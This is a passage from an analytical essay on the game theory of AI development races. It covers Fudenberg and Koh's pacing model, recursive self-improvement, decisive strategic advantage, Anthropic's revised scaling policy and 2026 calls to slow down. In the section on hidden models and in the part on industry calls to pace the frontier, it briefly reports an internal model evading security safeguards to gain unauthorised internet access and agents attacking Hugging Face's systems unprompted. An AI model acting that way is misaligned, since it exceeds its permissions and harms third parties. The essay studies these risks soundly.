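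Both remedies delay deployment to the same point, but when the AI is worth 112.5, sharing leaves each state with an expected payoff of 0, while liability leaves each with −40. The planner's sum under liability is still zero only because it includes the forfeited money that someone else can expect to receive. Sharing should therefore be easier for the two states to accept. However, it requires the winner to keep its word. Courts can help ensure that a company does so, but perhaps nobody can ensure that a state does once it has become all-powerful.

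For AI systems that might modify themselves, the danger need not cancel out. If an AI accidentally changes its own goals, it alone loses what it was trying to protect. This is why, in the earlier examples, a high enough risk to its goals made such an AI hold back even against a rival that modified itself.

### What if the rival might wait?

In Tan's comparison, a state that doesn't deploy becomes the follower, which means its rival is certain to deploy. Tan defends this by pointing out that the race is already under way. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues describes an earlier moment, when each side can still choose whether to race. In that model, restraint is an equilibrium if the danger is large enough.

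A worse catastrophe gives a state more reason to hold back, unless the state is certain that its rival will deploy, in which case the expected damage is the same whatever it does. As in the Stag Hunts above, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is at least the gain from deploying divided by the expected damage. If the AI is worth 50, the follower gets nothing and a catastrophe does 200 in damage, the gain is 30 and the expected damage 40, so a state should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to do so. That threshold rises to 62.5% if a catastrophe does 400 in damage, and to 92.5% if it does 2,000.

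Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence illustrates the same point. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, because its rival fears retaliation. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −40, and the threshold for acting rises with the size of the disaster.

But one moment of hope may not be enough to keep both states waiting, because Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at a single point in time. Suppose both states expect the AI to be worth more than 62.5 one day, with the danger unchanged. Someone would profit by deploying then, so each state would want to deploy just before the other. Each would plan to deploy earlier and earlier, back to when the AI is worth only 12.5, just as the same reasoning led back to date 2 in the first example. If both expect the AI never to be worth more than 62.5, or expect an agreement to keep holding when it is, they can go on waiting.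 Tan's conclusion is therefore sound for states that believe the race is bound to end in deployment, but much weaker for states that don't.

Monitoring helps while a rival is far from being able to deploy. Tan expects a state that can verify this to use the time for safety. Once the rival gets close, the same information can lead the state to rush to deploy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* that no real race was under way, because governments were investing too little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing to make other kinds of progress, which also casts doubt on the idea that two states are competing for the same prize. These objections apply better to governments than to companies, since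 the leading companies are clearly competing to release the strongest model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the payoffs. They start from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the winner may gain less than it hopes. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true only in the strict sense. Racing and restraint now both give 3 against a rival who holds back, but against a rival who races, racing still gives 1 and restraint 0. A side that sees any chance of its rival racing therefore still has a higher expected payoff from racing.

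The paper's better argument is that each side's choice influences the other's. Suppose the rival is 80% likely to hold back if it sees restraint, but only 40% likely if it sees racing. With the same payoffs, restraint then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 1.8. The paper takes no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, on the grounds that such certainty is unrealistic.

### Would self-improvement win such a prize?

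The largest possible prize is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so great that others can no longer resist its holder or make it keep its promises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea and defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Recursive self-improvement (RSI) offers a route to it because gains can compound, so a small lead could grow before anyone else caught up. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

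Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the leader would gain so much. Being superior to today's AI is different from being superior to a rival's AI that is only one step behind. If capability came in numbered levels, an advantage might be decisive only when the leader reached level 30 while everyone else was at level 15. Military power also depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes the same objection to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, asking how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when energy, logistics and alliances matter too.

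A second group of reasons concerns diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to its rivals. Rivals can train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*. They can also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

Diffusion is a good objection to permanent dominance under present conditions, but RSI could change them. Rivals can distil a model only if they can see its answers. A company could prevent this by keeping its best AI for its own research, though it would give up some revenue. The heavy redactions in METR's assessment suggest that Anthropic already thinks details of its research are worth hiding from competitors.

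Copying a model also doesn't give a rival the computers to run it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If research computing were divided the same way, the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress would give China about 40% of the American pace, even with equally good researchers and AI models, so stealing the best model would close the gap only for a while.

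Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last doubt is that a rapid intelligence explosion makes a loss of control more likely, and if control is lost, no state or company would hold the advantage. This is a strong reason to want nobody to race, but in Tan's model the risk hardly discourages a state that is sure its rival will deploy. If the chance that the AI works falls from 80% to 40%, the value the AI must have for leading to beat following rises only from 12.5 to 25.

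### How long leads last

The gap between the best commercial models and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how fast advances spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the number of days since a public commercial model first reached the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when it came out in early November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Other major open-weight models were between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

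Three months is near the short end of the available estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may make rivals look closer than they are.

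The leading companies are even closer to one another. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index on October 23, 2026, and Google's best model was close behind with a score of 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart and colleagues reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is eight points above Google's October score, a difference as large as the average gap between open and closed models.

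All these comparisons use public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This is a serious limitation for RSI because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor, and outsiders can't see that lead.

Short leads also don't show that the race is harmless. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can drive its rivals out of a race. Whether it can depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. AI companies that are behind evidently still can, or think they can, since they keep spending enormous sums to try. If automated research made leapfrogging impossible, even a lead of a few weeks might decide the race.

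A gap can also stay short without ever closing. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming useful for more valuable tasks.

### What three months are worth when progress speeds up

How much capability a lead in months provides depends on the pace of progress. One measure of capability is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. METR's latest estimate is that this length doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that pace, a model 93 days ahead can do tasks about 1.8 times as long.

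Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) made a similar calculation with a longer lag of 4.4 months and a slower doubling time of 5.5 months, and got a ratio of 1.74. Faster progress can therefore cancel the effect of a shorter lag. Mozilla also estimated that open models were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones, so they were catching up on that measure.

Nobody knows whether AI research will keep accelerating once it is fully automated. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into steps. A better model must add a lot of research labour, the extra labour must speed up research without being held back by a shortage of computing power, and the research must produce another better model. METR's findings at Anthropic made Davidson much more confident about the first step but only a little more confident about the last, and a shortage of computing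 power remains plausible. Davidson concludes that continued acceleration "could go either way".

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes four months, and a rival always follows the same path three months behind. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's if each later doubling takes more, the same or less time than the one before.

| Doublings completed by the leader | Each takes 20% more time | Each takes the same time | Each takes 20% less time |
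|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 15 |

The lead is three months in every cell, but its value ranges from almost nothing if progress slows to enormous if progress keeps accelerating. A one-time jump in speed would also make the lead more valuable. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that. Starting from METR's doubling time, that speedup would raise the value of a three-month lead from 1.8 times to between 3 and 6 times.

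Even a fifteenfold lead lasts only three months if the rival stays on the same path. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop the rival from following, for example by disabling its computers or taking over its markets. A large advantage in software might make this possible, but anything that requires new factories would probably take too long. The evidence therefore supports a temporary advantage better than a decisive one, although a decisive advantage becomes more plausible as progress gets faster.

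Players who expect such acceleration have more reason to pre-empt, and the leader loses more by being cautious. In the table's first row, a company that stops for a month to test its systems ends up with about five-sixths of the capability it would otherwise have had. After ten doublings, each faster than the last, a month's pause would leave it with less than a third.

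## Racing and restraint over time

A company loses much less by pausing if its rivals pause too, and it can speed up again if they don't. Most of the games so far leave this out, because each player chooses only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment and watch each other do so. They ask when firms that care only about profit would hold AI development to a safe pace without government enforcement.

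### Two firms and a moving safety line

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for two units of time adds 2. Safety, which stands for alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the safety line. It could come at any moment during that time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Because the danger depends on where the frontier is, a firm that pauses above the line remains in danger until safety catches up.

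In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with capability *A* facing a rival with capability *B* earns a profit of e^(*αA* − *βB*). Its profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. They assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

Let *α* be 2, *β* be 1 and *g* be 0.5, and let the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The *hazard*, the rate at which disaster strikes, is assumed to be the same everywhere above the safety line. A hazard of 0.7 means about a 50% chance of disaster within one unit of time. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, exactly along the line. For two firms that start level on the line and never change their speed, the model's formulas give these payoffs per unit of current profit.

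| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Racing while the rival paces | Pacing while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

If each firm had to choose its speed once and could not change it, the top row would be a Deadlock, the middle row a Prisoner's Dilemma and the bottom row a Stag Hunt. The middle row changes most when the firms can respond to each other.

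### When racing and pacing are equilibria

The main theorem has two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, which are 0.5 and 1 in the example.

- Below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible. Either firm can race and secure at least the payoff from mutual racing, whatever its rival does, and that is more than pacing would give it.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not.

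Each cutoff marks the point where the danger starts to outweigh the growth a firm gives up by pacing. A firm that paces instead of racing gains 1 − *g* less capability per unit of time, which slows its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival also paces, the firm recovers (1 − *g*)*β* of that growth. Mutual restraint is therefore worthwhile at a lower hazard than restraint by one firm.

If the hazard rises with distance from the line, the cutoffs apply to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the line worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

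In this model's equilibria, each firm's speed depends only on the current levels of capability and safety, and it must be a best reply in every possible situation, including those the firms would normally never reach. Above the upper cutoff, racing is not an equilibrium because a firm that is ahead would do better to slow down for a while. A rival's threat to race whatever happens is then hard to believe, so a firm can pause, let the rival take the lead and rely on the rival's own wish to avoid a disaster.

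Fudenberg and Koh find that, in a related version of the model, mutual racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard if the test for equilibrium is loosened to allow such unbelievable threats. Great danger therefore ends a race only if each firm trusts the other to see the danger and respond sensibly, which the fanatics in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists, would not do.

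Below the lower cutoff, at a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing to pacing, even though a disaster is certain to strike eventually if they race forever. This equilibrium suits the two firms but may be terrible for everyone else, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would be more willing to pace.

### Why one firm cannot end a race alone

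Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader slows down to move along the line while the rival races, so the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

If the rival always races, it then pushes the frontier past the line, and the leader has no reason to hold back. The leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

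If the rival instead stops racing once it is level, both firms pace from then on. In that case, the leader's payoff from the same slowdown is about 0.370 under the model's formulas. Whether slowing down is wise therefore depends on what the rival does after catching up, when the leader has already given up its advantage.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind generally races until it draws level, a leader that is willing to pace waits for it, and level firms pace together. With a constant hazard of 0.7, however, a leader more than about 0.1 ahead would rather race forever, because it would have to wait too long and give up too much. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead allowed the leader to be careful, but that race had a finish line. Here, a leader keeps earning more as long as it stays ahead.

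Restraint also has to begin early. At the same hazard, two firms that are level will wait for safety to catch up only if they are no more than 0.035 above the line. Beyond that, waiting would expose them to danger for too long while their profits stood still. They could race that far in 0.07 units of time, with only about a 5% chance of a disaster along the way. Firms that keep racing until a serious accident happens may therefore already be too far above the line to want to slow down.

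### How the threat of a race keeps the peace

In the middle row of the table, a firm that races while its rival paces gets 0.455, more than the 0.400 it gets when both pace. Mutual pacing can still survive because the rival would stop pacing in response. If the rival sees the first firm racing and immediately does the same, the first firm gains no lead and gets 0.370.

Firms can turn this into a rule known as a *grim trigger*, under which each firm paces as long as both have always paced and races forever after any departure. The threat is believable at moderate hazards because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under these conditions the rule sustains permanent pacing whenever mutual pacing is at least as good for both firms as mutual racing. Their proof covers a broad range of profit functions, not only the one in the example. In the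 bottom row, neither firm needs the threat, since racing gives only 0.370 even against a rival that never reacts.

Rivals in a Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore restrain themselves if they meet repeatedly and can see what the other is doing. If the firms are patient enough, they can even do better than pacing by taking turns developing beyond the line. At a hazard of 0.7, taking turns requires a discount rate below 1.3, whereas the example uses 3.

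The grim trigger is fragile in practice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms never misread each other, but a real company might mistake a rival's ordinary training run for an attempt to pull ahead. Under the grim trigger, one such mistake would start a permanent race. A milder punishment would limit the damage from a mistake but would deter less.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L*. A firm's progress becomes visible to its rival, and affects profits and danger, only after *L* units of time.

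A firm can now race undetected and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. It keeps this lead for as long as both firms survive, because they race at the same speed from then on. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
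| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

When the hazard is 0.7, restraint can last only if cheating is discovered before the cheating firm's lead exceeds 0.1. If the hazard is below 0.5, restraint cannot last even when cheating is discovered immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. One way is to admit an outside evaluator such as METR, which would shorten or remove the lag before competitors learn of that progress. But the redactions to METR's report limit what competitors can learn, and the process is still slow. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates the industry's acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026, and METR was still collecting Anthropic's data in October.

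The assumption that an unreleased model does no harm is doubtful. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. If hidden models can cause disasters, a company that races in secret also endangers rivals that cannot react.

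### What self-improvement would change

Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, and in their model a more capable AI does not make research faster. What follows is therefore inferred from the model rather than proved in their paper.

Suppose AI speeds up capability research but not safety research, so that *g* falls relative to the top speed. If *g* drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the cutoffs rise from 0.5 and 1 to 0.9 and 1.8. A hazard of 0.7, which used to allow pacing, now allows only racing. Mutual racing still gives each firm 0.370, but mutual pacing now gives 0.345 instead of 0.400 because pacing firms grow much more slowly.

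In Fudenberg and Koh's model, relatively slow safety work makes racing riskier because the frontier pulls further ahead of safety, but it never makes pacing easier. They assume that danger rises with this gap at a steady or slowing rate, and show that slower safety work then never raises the effective hazard by a larger proportion than it raises the cutoffs.

Lowering *g* to 0.1 probably understates the problem, because it represents slower safety research rather than faster capability research. If the top speed rises from 1 to 5 while safety still advances at 0.5, the cutoffs become (5 − 0.5)(*α* − *β*) and (5 − 0.5)*α*, or 4.5 and 9, provided that firms discount the future heavily enough for their payoffs to remain finite. Each month of racing now adds more profit, so a firm will stop racing only if each month also carries more danger. Self-improvement could raise the danger that much,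 but restraint would then become possible again only because failure had become far more likely.

Secrecy would also be more rewarding if greater capability sped up research. Even without this feedback, a firm that races in secret gains a lead of 0.9*L* instead of 0.5*L* when *g* is 0.1. If its hidden model also speeds up its research, its lead will still be growing when its rival finds out. The threat of a race then deters the firm less, because it expects to win.

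AI may speed up safety research too. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, safety still advances at half the top speed, but the cutoffs rise to 2.5 and 5. Pacing then remains possible at the old level of danger relative to progress, but not at the old level of danger per month.

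Pacing becomes easier if safety gains more than capability. With a top speed of 1 and *g* at 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so at a hazard of 0.7 pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is. This result assumes that danger jumps as soon as the frontier crosses the line. If danger starts at zero and grows gradually, racing firms stay only slightly ahead of fast-moving safety work and run little risk. In the example, racing can then remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1, as long as each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard.

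In the game-theoretic model, safety also improves on its own, which real companies cannot count on. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the AI models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. On that view, *g* depends on how capable AI models already are and how many people study them.

### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

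In 2023, Anthropic promised something close to unconditional pacing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other developers did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it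 "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the promise to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that its own risks are contained, Anthropic will match their precautions, and delay until it can. The appendix was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

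Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. If a close rival is bound to race, a firm that pauses lets the rival take the lead without reducing the danger. Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead resembles the slowdown that reduced the leader's payoff from 0.3448 to 0.3396, a loss of only 1.5%. A company might well accept that loss if it cared even a little about the harm a disaster would do to others. The promise to match careful competitors resembles pacing between evenly matched firms.

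Anthropic can tell whether either promise applies only if it knows what rivals are doing, and it expects that in many cases it will not have enough information. Anthropic also based the change on a forecast. It wrote that rivals had not yet forced such a choice on it, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also explained its new policy by saying that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The company had also found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and by the time longer studies were finished, stronger models were available. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game-theoretic model always know exactly where the safety line is. Two companies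 that don't know could each sincerely believe that they are pacing while both are above it.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from AI companies worthless. This loss of trust matters in the middle range, where a firm slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same after catching up. However, Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original policy, so rivals do sometimes follow an example, at least when they give up little by doing so.

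### The calls to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026, people throughout the industry were asking for a way to slow down together. In June, Anthropic argued that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

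In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and by September more than 1,300 had. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but does not call for an immediate one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Such knowledge is valuable when each company is worried but unsure whether its rivals are, although most signatories do not decide how fast their employers develop AI.

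Amodei's essay followed in September. Besides the acceleration of AI research, it cites an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei proposes three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
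- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with the call to slow down. Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage. That assurance would be useless in a one-time game, but it is useful if the companies can watch each other and respond. Amodei's evaluators may therefore be the most important part of the plan.

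Martin also describes strong pressure against slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. In the model's terms, investors expect *α* to be large.

### From words to delays

Delays are better evidence of restraint than essays because they require a sacrifice. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

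On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company wanted to better protect its models against theft and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if this work was not finished. 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more and adds that Anthropic was moving over 100 technical staff to safety-related projects.

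If the delay set back all of Anthropic's progress by six weeks, the tasks its AI could do would be about 23% shorter than without the delay, given METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The true setback is probably smaller, because researchers can keep working on other improvements while they wait. Moving staff to safety also makes safety advance faster, which firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot do.

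Lotz reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. This measure is aimed most directly at self-improvement, because it interrupts the feedback from one model to the next, but it is small. If a company trained such a model every 90 days, it would go without each new model's help for about a sixth of that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

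The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says the company wants AI developers to agree on those limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability. OpenAI says the limits should evolve over time, which Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He also says OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, a standard gauge of how well a language model predicts text.

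In December, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how fast their models were advancing, but they disagreed about what unit to use and when to slow down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026). This matters because a company can respond to a rival that stops pacing itself only if it can tell that this has happened. As long as the companies use different measures, each can appear by its own measure to be keeping to the limit while the other appears to be racing.

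The delays are consistent with the pacing equilibrium but don't establish that the companies are in it. OpenAI acted after an incident, and better security protects Anthropic's own business. Competitors' response to Anthropic's six-week delay would be more informative. The delay will resemble the slowdown worth 0.370 in the model if they catch up and then ease off, or the one worth 0.3396 if they catch up and keep racing. In the second case, the next company will have less reason to slow down.

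### Would pacing protect the companies already ahead?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh mention the warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should police itself. The dispute is largely about who should set the pace, since Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom and calls the existing race a recipe for the worst outcomes.

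Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a commercial motive for slowing down, since spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot rule this out, because its assumptions exclude any reason to slow down for profit alone. Development costs nothing in the model, and *α* is larger than *β*, so firms always earn more when they advance together. If *β* were larger than *α*, because competition passed most of the gains on to customers, both firms would gain from slowing down together, as in a cartel, even if AI were perfectly safe. A company's willingness to slow down is therefore weak evidence that it fears a disaster, unless doing so clearly costs it money.

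However, the model's pacing equilibrium does not protect a leader. The leader waits on the safety line while its rival develops at full speed until the rival catches up. Anthropic's delay also gives its rivals time to catch up, whatever its motive. By contrast, a rule that slowed every company by the same proportion would preserve the order in which they started.

In his September essay, Amodei leans towards preserving that order, arguing that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the whole field, but believes it can also pull its rivals towards better safety practices.

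A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would largely answer the objection about incumbents, because smaller companies could still catch up. It would be safe to the extent that companies behind the frontier are harmless, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. But if a careless company could cause a disaster with a weaker model, letting it develop at full speed would increase the danger the limit was meant to reduce.

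## Why fast shifts in power can break a bargain

Pacing can last if each side can respond to the other's racing. A side that expects its rival to become too strong to respond to may launch a *preventive attack*, striking before the rival reaches that point.

### The puzzle of costly wars

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. Because war is costly, such a split always exists. An explanation for war therefore has to show why the two sides missed a better deal. It isn't enough to say that a state expected to gain from war or that no world government stopped it.

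Fearon found two convincing explanations. The first is private information. If both states are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust what the other says.

The second is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal exists that both sides prefer to fighting, but at least one would later gain by breaking it. Fearon also considered disputes over things nobody can divide, such as a throne. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replied that these are commitment problems too. Two claimants could draw lots with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting, if each could trust the other to accept the result.

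### Promises that a rising state cannot make

Suppose two states share a pie worth 1 every year, and each values next year's pie at 0.9 times this year's. A war gives the winner every pie from then on but destroys a tenth of each. The stronger state would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 40% chance from next year on.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the value of all present and future pies. The rising state can expect 18%, and the remaining 10% is lost. Both would therefore prefer to war a permanent split that gives the declining state 77% and the rising state 23%. But next year the rising state could expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% from a war, so it would no longer settle for 23%, whatever it promises today.

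The rising state could offer all of this year's pie, which is 10% of the total value, but from next year it would offer only enough to prevent a war, which is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. The declining state would get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36, or about 42%, so it attacks.

In general, if *p* is the declining state's chance of winning, it fights when

0.9 × (*p* now − 0.9 × *p* next year) > 0.1.

Here the left side is 0.396.

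Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later. Iraq was never going to invade the United States after taking Kuwait in 1990, but control of so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. The declining state also has its own commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position wouldn't weaken and it would have no need to attack now.

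The calculation assumes that the rising state sets the terms. Powell uses a more general test, based on the most that anyone could believably offer the declining state. The rising state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so from next year it can leave its rival at most 46%. Adding this year's pie brings the declining state's total to about 51%, still well below 72%. In the formula, Powell's test raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.19.

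In Powell's equivalent version of this condition, a bargain breaks down if the amount the rising state can secure by force grows by more than peace would save. In the example, that amount grows by 3.06 pies, from 1.8 to 4.86 (5.4 discounted by a year), while peace saves only one pie.

### Speed matters as well as size

Now suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 80% to 40% in twenty yearly steps of two percentage points. In the first year the left side of the formula is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.78), or about 0.088, which is too low for war, and it falls every year after that. If the rising state sets the terms, the declining state's share of the pie shrinks from 88% in the first year to 54% in the twentieth and 36% thereafter. The declining state loses as much power as before, but it would never gain by fighting.

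If the steps are monthly instead, the peace fails. The table shows what the declining state gets by fighting and the most it could get from a lasting peace, both as percentages of the value of all the pies.

| How the chance of winning falls from 80% to 40% | Fighting now | Peace, if the rising state sets the terms | Peace, on the best believable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, a year from now | 72% | 42% | 51% |
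| Twenty yearly steps | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| Twenty monthly steps | 72% | 46% | 55% |
| Twenty yearly steps, with more patient states | 72% | 65% | 71% |

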